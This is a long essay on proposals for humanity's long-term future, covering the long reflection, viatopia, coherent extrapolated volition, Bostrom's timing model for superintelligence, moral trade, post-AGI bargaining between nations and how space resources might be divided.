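The idea of the long reflection comes from Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places it after humanity has reached existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and will stay low. People would then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Ord suggested that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million years. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute in which the reflection could last perhaps tens of thousands of years and people might improve their own minds to help.

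Ord gave more detail in reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, published in July 2026. He would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of its future. He imagines it happening before superintelligence, with help from narrower, safer tools such as programs that prove theorems. Most new technology could go ahead, but people would delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they had shown that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. He wouldn't set up a formal body to run the reflection, because a fixed procedure could trap everyone in a mistake.

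### A society that is halfway there

In Forethought's January 2026 essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome (one at the 99.99th percentile). On the figures he used to compare survival with flourishing, the expected value of the future is now about 8% of the value of the best feasible one, so it would have to rise about sixfold to reach that threshold.

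The threshold oddly treats a society with an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction the same as one that is certain to get a future half as good as the best. Both score exactly 50%, although the second has no chance of a near-best future. For people who don't think value can be measured this way, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Neither society would meet it, which suggests that this definition is closer to what he wants.

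To describe a viatopia, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, "primary goods". MacAskill's provisional list of *societal* primary goods, which help a society whatever future it is aiming for, is:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- ways for people to cooperate instead of fighting wars or competing at everyone's expense
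- arrangements that let people benefit from trade
- hardly any risk of catastrophe

A dictator would find all five useful, so the list can't be enough. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction: many futures remain possible, people are able and motivated to examine their values, people come to accept better arguments over time, decisions help people get what they value, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

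The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. Another would be a world of many communities that people could join or leave, in which nobody deliberated on behalf of everyone.

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | An AI's prediction of everyone alive | People, through philosophy, politics, religion and science | Left open |
| What is forbidden meanwhile | Whatever people's extrapolated wishes clearly oppose | Radical steps that could be irreversible, including superintelligence | Nothing specific, but society should avoid closing off good futures |
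| Who enforces it | The AI | Left open | Left open, though the arrangements must be stable |
| What ends it | Extrapolated humanity replaces the AI or shuts it down | People become confident enough to take the radical steps | Society moves on to a near-best future |

One of MacAskill's readers suggested that a viatopia should never end. A society that commits to a grand vision may be wrong about it, so it might do better to treat every answer as provisional. That would rule out some good things, such as settling a distant galaxy, because the decision can't be reversed once the ships have left.

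### Whether reflection makes values better

All three proposals assume that people who reflect in good conditions tend to end up with better values. Ord's evidence is the last three thousand years, in which morality improved dramatically although very few people were free to think about it. He expects humanity to reach better values if it removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time.

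This evidence is weaker than it looks. We judge the past by our own values, so any path that led to them would look like progress to us. A reader of Dai's essay also argued that technology caused much of the improvement, because machines made slaves less useful and video made public kindness more rewarding. The reader added that people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If technology caused the improvement, more thinking might not continue it. Still, many people with nothing to gain from abolition campaigned against slavery, so argument probably played some part.

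Even if reflection improves some people's values, a near-best future may need much more. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare such a future to a small island that a ship could reach if it navigated well, meaning that society found the right moral view and was motivated to follow it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this is unlikely, because agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating all at once. Most resources could go to other uses even if none of these conditions failed badly. Suppose that people who reflect seriously own 90% of the world's resources, that those who then reach the right view own 70% of that share, and that those who act on it own half of what remains. Only about 32% of the world's resources would go to the best use.

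Which of the three conditions is hardest to meet depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, everyone who reflects is looking for the same facts, and superintelligent advisers might help find them. But knowing what is right doesn't always make people do it, as the example of animal cruelty suggests, and the truth could be so strange or demanding that few would want to follow it. Some realists reply that nobody can sincerely accept a moral truth without being moved by it. In that case, people who disliked an argument's conclusion might refuse to accept it.

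Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. MacAskill suggests that, for them, the "correct" view can mean the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection. Motivation is then much less of a problem, because the preferences are her own. But two people could both reflect perfectly, by their own standards, and end up with preferences so different that each finds the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

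Present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would converge after reflection. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values friendship can both support ending poverty, but they would disagree completely about whether to fill a galaxy with blissful minds that have no friends. Another reader of Dai's essay compared moral judgements about unfamiliar cases to extending a trend line far beyond the data. The result of reflection may also depend on details that nobody thinks important, such as whether a person reads Western or Eastern philosophy first, because what she learns early affects how she understands everything later.

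Yudkowsky also thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory, so he designed his AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. His proposal therefore depends less on convergence, but this limits what the AI could achieve. If those wishes agreed only that nobody should starve or be tortured, the AI could prevent both but would leave undecided how to use most galaxies.

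### Reflection that goes wrong

Dai doubts that lack of time is humanity's main problem. He lists eight human flaws he expects to be hard to fix even with AI's help. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad. Much of what they want is power and status, which can't increase for everyone at once. In most places, morality works partly as a contest for status in which careful thought counts against a person. People are also easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible philosophical arguments. If he is right, a thousand years of reflection could make people more confident without making them wiser, and an AI that sincerely helped them think could speed this up.

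He cites FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, as a case of people trying to do as much good as possible while overrating their own judgement. A critic replied that it looked more like fraud and bad incentives. But the worry about manipulation doesn't depend on that case. One reader imagined a woman making slow progress on finding the prime factors of an enormous number, until a hypnotist convinces her that the answer is 2 × 2. She thanks him for the information. In the same way, people could absorb a harmful idea during a long reflection and believe they had learned something.

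An anti-realist can object that the number's factors don't depend on what anyone thinks, while a person's values may be whatever she arrives at by a process she endorses. This makes the comparison less exact, but she would presumably not endorse hypnosis, so she would still need to recognise it when it happened.

Ord agrees with most of Dai's concerns and regards fixing these flaws as part of the long reflection, but he would reduce the other risks first and then reflect. Dai believes that humanity can't be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because flawed people might stop reflecting too early or get stuck with bad values. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is plausible if ideas spread from person to person, as they did in the past, but less plausible if a few AI models write most of what people read.

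### The authority that a pause would need

*The Precipice* places the long reflection after humanity has become safe, but keeping humanity safe for centuries could require somebody very powerful. This is the main complaint in Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices, made in similar ways by many people, add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto it, and the regime might last for ever.

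Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all change. His reply answers much of Hanson's objection, since a society whose members may invent medicines, move house and change their laws needn't be static. The reply also partly answers *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, which warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their ability to improve morally.

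But even a narrow ban would have to hold for a very long time. If each year brings a 0.5% chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence, a ban has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000. To keep the risk that low, an authority would need to watch all large-scale computing, and perhaps small-scale too as chips improved. It would then hold much of the power that people were supposed to be working out how to use well.

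Ordinary medicine could also make the ban harder to maintain. In the forum discussion, one reader doubted that any government could pay for research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding people to live past 120 until philosophers had decided whether an ageless society was a good idea. Other readers thought a shorter pause was more realistic, particularly if a disaster had frightened the American and Chinese governments into cooperating. Such a pause might last decades, which would be valuable but wouldn't be the long reflection that Ord describes.

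In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more ways a pause could backfire. Research could move to less careful countries or to armies exempt from the rules. Building strong powers to enforce the pause could make the future more totalitarian, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers the idea of the leading company using its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would be only a few months.

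### Reflecting without a "we"

MacAskill's essay drew the objection that no "we" exists to decide where society should go. Eight billion people can't all deliberate together, but none of the three proposals strictly requires that. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would conclude, so they wouldn't have to meet or even agree to talk. Ord points out that moral progress has never had a formal structure. People can support MacAskill's societal primary goods for different reasons, just as rival companies can all want good roads.

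The difficulty returns when somebody has to start the process. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers would decide whose minds to include, and he admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He would begin with the people alive at the time and let them choose whether to add chimpanzees. An AI that instead granted each individual's wishes would have to decide what counts as an individual, and it might take an infant's wishes so literally that the infant never grew into an adult. Yudkowsky therefore prefers a collective procedure, which could later hand control to individuals. He thinks an individual procedure could never switch to a collective one.

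To avoid favouring himself, he asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right. He would tell them to distrust their present views and include the whole world in the extrapolation, so he thinks he should do the same. This is a fair way to choose a procedure, but it persuades only builders who already fear they might be wrong, which excludes a government that is sure of its values.

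### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, delaying it by a century to reflect would deprive nearly everyone now alive of the chance to benefit. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argued that this hardly matters from the point of view of all future generations. His 2026 paper instead takes what he calls a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

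He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the choice is between launching it now, with a probability $x$ that it kills everyone at once, and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

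People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate afterwards (1/1400), $p_0$ the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. Average life expectancy is highest if people wait for

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

years, or launch at once if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

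| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year | It removes 10% | It removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

These delays are all far too short for a long reflection, because waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of research removes less risk than the year's ordinary deaths add. The risk at that point is $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people concerned only with their own life expectancy should accept about a 19% chance that everyone dies.

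People wouldn't all accept the same risk. By the same formula, someone with 8 years left to live should want to launch when the risk falls to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner.

Most people don't try to maximise their expected years of life. Bostrom says that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He adds this caution to later versions of the model, along with impatience and a better quality of life after launch. These additions change the delays but seldom make them very long. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, while researchers study the finished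 system.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper doesn't claim to support any particular policy, and Bostrom says in the forum discussion of it that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be one voice among several in a "moral parliament".

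For anyone deciding whether to reflect first, the larger gap is that only the death of everyone counts as failure in the model. If superintelligence cured all diseases but also fixed one dictator's values in place permanently, that would count as a success. The long reflection is meant to prevent that outcome, so the formula can't show that it isn't worth the wait. It does show that waiting would do harm, mostly to people who are already old or ill.

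Better medicine could reduce the number of people who die during a long wait. Bostrom considers a world that expects to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years in that world would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten would now. Since Ord's version of the long reflection allows medical research to continue, the death rate could fall as the reflection went on, though too late for many people alive today.

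A viatopia that came after superintelligence could avoid most of the harm of delay, because the machines would cure diseases first and people would then reflect for as long as they liked. But people would have to build superintelligence while they still had all the flaws on Dai's list, and trust whoever controlled it to leave the larger questions open.

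## Dividing the future among people who disagree

People who still disagree after long reflection could divide up the future instead of trying to agree. Each group might take some of the galaxies, or get its way on the decisions it cares about most. Nobody would have to change their mind, but people would have to keep the bargain, and everyone who wants a share would need something to bargain with.

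### Trading between moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. If they both give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both admire, each thinks the world is better off. The deal can still work if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the two campaign gifts together as equivalent to $500 for their own side, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for the campaign.

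Trade could achieve much more between someone with satiable values and someone with linear ones. Suppose a woman and a man each own half of each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. She wants the whole Milky Way to be a free and peaceful society and doesn't care about anything beyond it. He wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds. The table gives the value of each outcome by each person's own standards, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

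| | Her view | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of every galaxy | 50% | 50% |
| She takes the Milky Way and he takes the rest | 100% | 99.999999995% |

She could hold out for more, since he would still gain if she also kept nine billion of the other galaxies, but she has no use for them. MacAskill concludes that society should give people with easily satisfied views what they need, because doing so takes so few resources. The trade depends on her not minding what he does elsewhere. If she thought his happy minds were slaves, she would be agreeing to let him do something terrible.

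Two people with linear values have much less to gain from bargaining with each other. Even if they found a use for their galaxies that both considered almost perfect, each would only double what they had. Such a use may also be hard to find. A hedonist and a lover of wisdom might settle on minds that are both blissful and wise, but the most efficient way to produce bliss probably produces little wisdom. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. MacAskill imagines two people who both care most about worship but believe in different gods, and each could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

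Moral trade is rare today, partly because it requires a lot of trust. If Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria's donations to the poor, she has to believe that he isn't eating it in secret and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which even Paul may not know. Better monitoring would help with the first problem but not much with the second. Strangers have managed simpler deals. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore.

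### Abundance and the wish for more

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler asks what rivals should do if AI is about to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold. He answers that they should aim for "Paretotopia" (sometimes written "Paretopia"), a range of outcomes in which everybody gains enormously. His argument that securing some share matters much more than enlarging it depends on there soon being far more to share.

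Suppose two countries have equal resources now, and each tenfold increase counts as one step up. The table shows how many steps a country moves, depending on its share of the new total.

| Share of the new total | If the total grows by half | If it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.43 steps | +3.26 steps |
| 50% | +0.18 steps | +3.00 steps |
| 10% | −0.52 steps | +2.30 steps |

With ordinary growth, a country that gets a tenth of the total ends up poorer than it started. With thousandfold growth, it ends up 200 times richer. If a country could have half of the new total peacefully, and a failed attempt to grab 90% would leave it with a tenth of what it has today, then with thousandfold growth the attempt is a mistake whenever the chance of failure is above 6%. With ordinary growth, the limit is 18%.

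However, moving from half to 90% adds about a quarter of a step in both columns. On this scale, abundance gives countries more to lose but doesn't make a larger share less attractive. A 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes this in a footnote but replies that real people don't follow the formula. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. That seems right about most people's private spending, and it is probably what the argument relies on.

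This argument fails for anyone with linear values, meaning they value resources in proportion to the amount. However large the total is, they consider 90% of it 1.8 times as good as half, so they would accept up to a 44% chance of ending with nothing to try for 90%. The argument also fails for people who want to be richer than their neighbours, since growth cannot put everyone ahead. The 2024 essay admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem. A country may also want 90% because it fears what its rival would do with half. Drexler hopes purely defensive weapons could remove that fear, but he presents this only as something engineers might achieve.

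### Agreeing before anyone has won

Many governments' values presumably lie between satiable and linear. Suppose two countries are racing for control of all resources, the loser gets nothing, and each values resources by their square root, so four times as much is twice as good. If each is equally likely to win, the race has an expected value of 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half of the resources is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so both should agree to share. Bostrom's case for adopting the common good principle early rests on the same reasoning.

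The agreement gets harder to reach as one country pulls ahead. A country with a chance $p$ of winning will accept a share $s$ only if $\sqrt{s} \geq p$, so it needs a share of at least $p^2$.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

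The leader would rather race than accept half the resources once its chance of winning is above about 71%. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) assumes more cautious countries, which value resources logarithmically. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. At even odds, the race is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Even a country with a 92% chance of winning would still accept an equal split. How long the two sides have to agree on a split therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra resources become less valuable to a government as it gains more, which nobody has measured.

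Signing an agreement doesn't remove the temptation to race. Under the square-root rule, a country that could break the agreement and win with 95% probability gets 0.95 from cheating and 0.71 from complying. Its rival can work this out in advance and may not sign. Enforcement therefore has to keep each side's chance of winning by cheating below 71%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast transition in which the first project to build AGI might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

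One way to do that is for the two countries to grow in step, watching each other closely, so that no single breach is decisive. Each could also keep the means to disable the other's systems. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked a little like this, by limiting defences so the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other. But the monitoring would be new and largely untested when the countries needed it most. A more modest deal, which expired after some years or covered only certain resources, would be easier to keep but would achieve less.

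Individuals could make early agreements too. For example, a woman might be someone who would devote herself to doing good only if there are moral facts, while her friend would want money more if there aren't. They could agree that he will pay her if an AI they both trust concludes that there are moral facts, and that she will pay him if it concludes that there aren't. Each would then have more money in the future where they most wanted it.

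All such deals bind people when they know least, which the long reflection is supposed to prevent. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests protections, including tests of whether people understand what they are signing and a cap on how much of their future resources they can stake. The cap seems the most important, because someone who lost everything after full automation could not earn it back. Such protections are harder to apply to a treaty between great powers, because a court that could cancel the treaty would need more power than either of them.

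### Causes that everyone values a little

The bargains so far give each side more of what it alone wants. People can also pool resources for something they all want slightly. Imagine a million people who each value a dollar given to a shared cause, by anyone, at 0.00001 of a dollar kept. A person who gives a dollar alone gets back a thousandth of a cent's worth of satisfaction, so nobody gives. But if all of them give a dollar, each receives

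$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 10$$

dollars' worth for the one dollar given up. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, uses the term "moral public goods" for causes of this kind, which people value for moral reasons whether or not they paid. Ending factory farming could be one.

The term "moral public goods" comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods*, which imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself. To a noble, giving a dollar to a peasant is therefore worth a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if all thousand nobles give a dollar, each noble values the combined gifts as much as ten dollars of her own. So a noble who gives nothing to charity could consistently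 vote to tax all nobles and give the money to peasants.

Each person would still prefer everyone else to pay. In the example of the million people, someone who keeps her dollar while the others give gets almost 11 dollars' worth instead of 10. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove that temptation, but if each person has a one in a million chance of refusing, perhaps by mistake, the contract fails 63% of the time. If it needs only 90% of the signatures, any one signature is unlikely to make a difference, and each person can hope that enough others will sign. Forethought adds that people who could edit their own values might stop caring about the cause before anyone asked them to pay.

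Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that taxation is the best method available, and that power should be widely spread among people a government can tax. A single ruler with the values in the example would never give, since nobody would match his dollar. If 50,000 people with those values each gave a dollar, each would get back only 50 cents' worth, and it would take 100,000 people for them to break even.

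This depends on the values being linear. Suppose instead that each person wants one unit of resources for private use and cares only faintly about the shared cause after that. Out of 1,000 units, a dictator would keep one and spend 999 on the cause, while a hundred equal citizens would keep one each and spend 900. Or people may give away a fixed fraction of their income however much good it does, in which case coordination would not change how much they give. As some evidence for this, MacAskill estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, although they can hardly need the rest.

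Forethought also proposes a route that needs no tax. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain enormous numbers of beings who reason much as we do. A person's decision to support a widely shared cause would then be evidence that those beings support it too, and under some theories of rational choice, that is a reason to support it. Even a dictator could be persuaded this way, but he would have to believe that these distant beings exist and accept a disputed theory of choice, so the approach is unreliable.

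Popular causes may also be bad. People might join forces to punish wrongdoers excessively, and a majority of taxpayers could make the minority pay for it. People also won't always choose the cause that benefits the most people. Someone who values a benefit to her nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

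### Who gets the galaxies

Most of the resources in these examples are in space and have no owners yet. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way. The article names only countries, but most lawyers think that companies can't own land there either, because no state could give them a valid title. Ownership of extracted material is more disputed. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract from an asteroid.

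The treaty therefore specifies who may not own a galaxy, but not who should decide what happens in it. A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. Four simple rules could replace or extend it.

| Rule | Who does well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First come | Whoever has the fastest ships | Rewards a reckless race |
| Auction | Whoever is richest at the time of sale | Someone must have the right to sell, and must share the proceeds |
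| Equal shares | Everyone alive at the time of division | Leaves out people born later |
| Common ownership | Whoever controls the common authority | That authority could become oppressive |

Dividing the future first come, first served is roughly what would happen if nobody enforced anything. It is the worst of the four options for most people, because a brief technical lead could become permanent superiority. Its one advantage is that it needs no agreement.

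Equal shares would give each of 8.3 billion people about 2.4 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Most people would have little idea what to do with theirs, and someone who cares only about the Milky Way would happily sell. After a few years of trading, the result might look much like that of an auction, except that everyone would have received something for their share. An auction could come close to this if it paid everyone an equal share of the proceeds, but otherwise people who owned no machines would get nothing. Buyers in an early sale would also pay little, since few people would yet understand what they were giving up.

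Common ownership could mean that people rent galaxies from a world authority, which pays out the rent or spends it on shared causes. Later generations could then change the terms. The 1979 Moon Agreement took a step toward common ownership by calling the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. If a common authority decided by majority vote, it might ban uses that a minority values highly and that harm nobody else.

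The rules could be combined or applied in stages. The discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post about a future with a permanent underclass, includes a proposal to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each more distant shell later. The first allocation would cover only about 1/2,500 of the Milky Way's disc, so a mistake would affect very little of the total. The difficulty would be stopping the first owners from using their head start to take the next shell.

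All four rules also assume that owners can keep what they are given. *On owning galaxies* argues that even an AI that nominally respected property rights could find some legal way to get people to sign everything away. Legal titles would be worth much more if people also had loyal AI advisers as capable as the other side's.

### Many communities and a way out

People who own shares of space still have to decide how to live together in it. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argues that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which anyone may found a community and try to attract members, everyone may leave, and nobody may impose a way of life on outsiders. A community could ban private property or alcohol as long as its members were free to go. People who disagree about the good life would not have to settle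 the argument, and they could learn from each other's experiments.

The framework suits disagreements about how to live one's own life better than disagreements about what anyone should be allowed to do. If one community tortures animals, the animals can't leave, and people elsewhere who object are supposed to put up with it. The framework also gives communities no way to fund moral public goods, since each would prefer the others to pay and could refuse to join any government that taxed it.

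The right to leave a community is worth little to someone whom no other community will admit. Nozick reasoned that a community has no motive to admit a person who takes more from it than the other members think she gives. Most people could once offer their work, but after full automation a person without property could offer only her company. That might be enough for a community of friends, but not for one of strangers. Nozick's framework therefore needs some prior division of wealth, which it can't provide.

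The right to leave a community also does not reliably protect people who never chose to join it. Nozick recognised that children are a difficult case, because someone has to make sure they learn what other lives are possible. Parents who want their children to stay would be the wrong people to do this. A digital mind designed to love its community would never want to leave, so the right to leave would not protect it.

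### Threats, weak hands and empty chairs

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to breed millions of them and make them suffer unless he hands over his galaxies. A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, but a threat leaves Bob worse off whether or not he gives in.

Threats that people carry out could ruin an otherwise excellent future. If 99% of resources produce good things and 1% go to the worst things possible, someone who weighs the two equally loses only two percentage points of value. Someone who thinks the worst things are 100 times as bad as the best are good values that future at $0.99 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill thinks society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. Courts already punish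 blackmail, but it is hard to define a threat precisely. If Alice threatens to breed animals, she might say that she had always meant to breed them and was only offering to stop. Even honest offers can have a similar effect. Ord points out that a man who sees vegetarians paying people to give up meat might start eating it so that they will pay him to stop.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested a technical defence. Bob could give the AI that bargains for him an extra aim that matters to no one, such as preventing anybody from making a metal sphere of a particular size. If the AI cared about this as much as about animal suffering, and making spheres took fewer resources than causing suffering, Alice would threaten to make spheres instead, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody. The defence would work only if Alice believed that the AI really had the aim, and Bob could still lose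 his galaxies.

Even without threats, the result of a bargain depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose two parties can share 100 units if they cooperate. If each would have 30 without a deal, and they divide the gain equally, they get 50 each. If one would have 60 and the other nothing, the same rule gives them 80 and 20. People who own no machines and whose labour nobody needs are close to the position of the party with nothing. They would do much better to bargain while employers and governments still depend on them, or to secure property and votes that they could fall back on later. The rich may also be easier to satisfy early on. Once they have everything they want for private use, MacAskill notes, they may value each additional unit as much as the last, and a modest share would then not be enough to get their agreement.

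Some of the people a bargain affects can't take part in it. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship agree to split the reachable galaxies equally. Each government prefers this to a race, and more than one political system survives. But the dictator's half could eventually hold far more people than have ever lived, all under a regime that none of them chose. The democracy might make the deal conditional on those people's right to leave, but it would then have to enforce that right inside the dictator's territory for as long as he or his successors ruled.

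Future people, animals and digital minds need somebody to speak for them. Giving each digital mind a vote would bring back the copying problem, so they might need a fixed number of trustees instead. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't block them. A trustee in a negotiation over galaxies would need at least the power to delay a deal. The parties present would have to grant that power, even though it would mostly be to their disadvantage.
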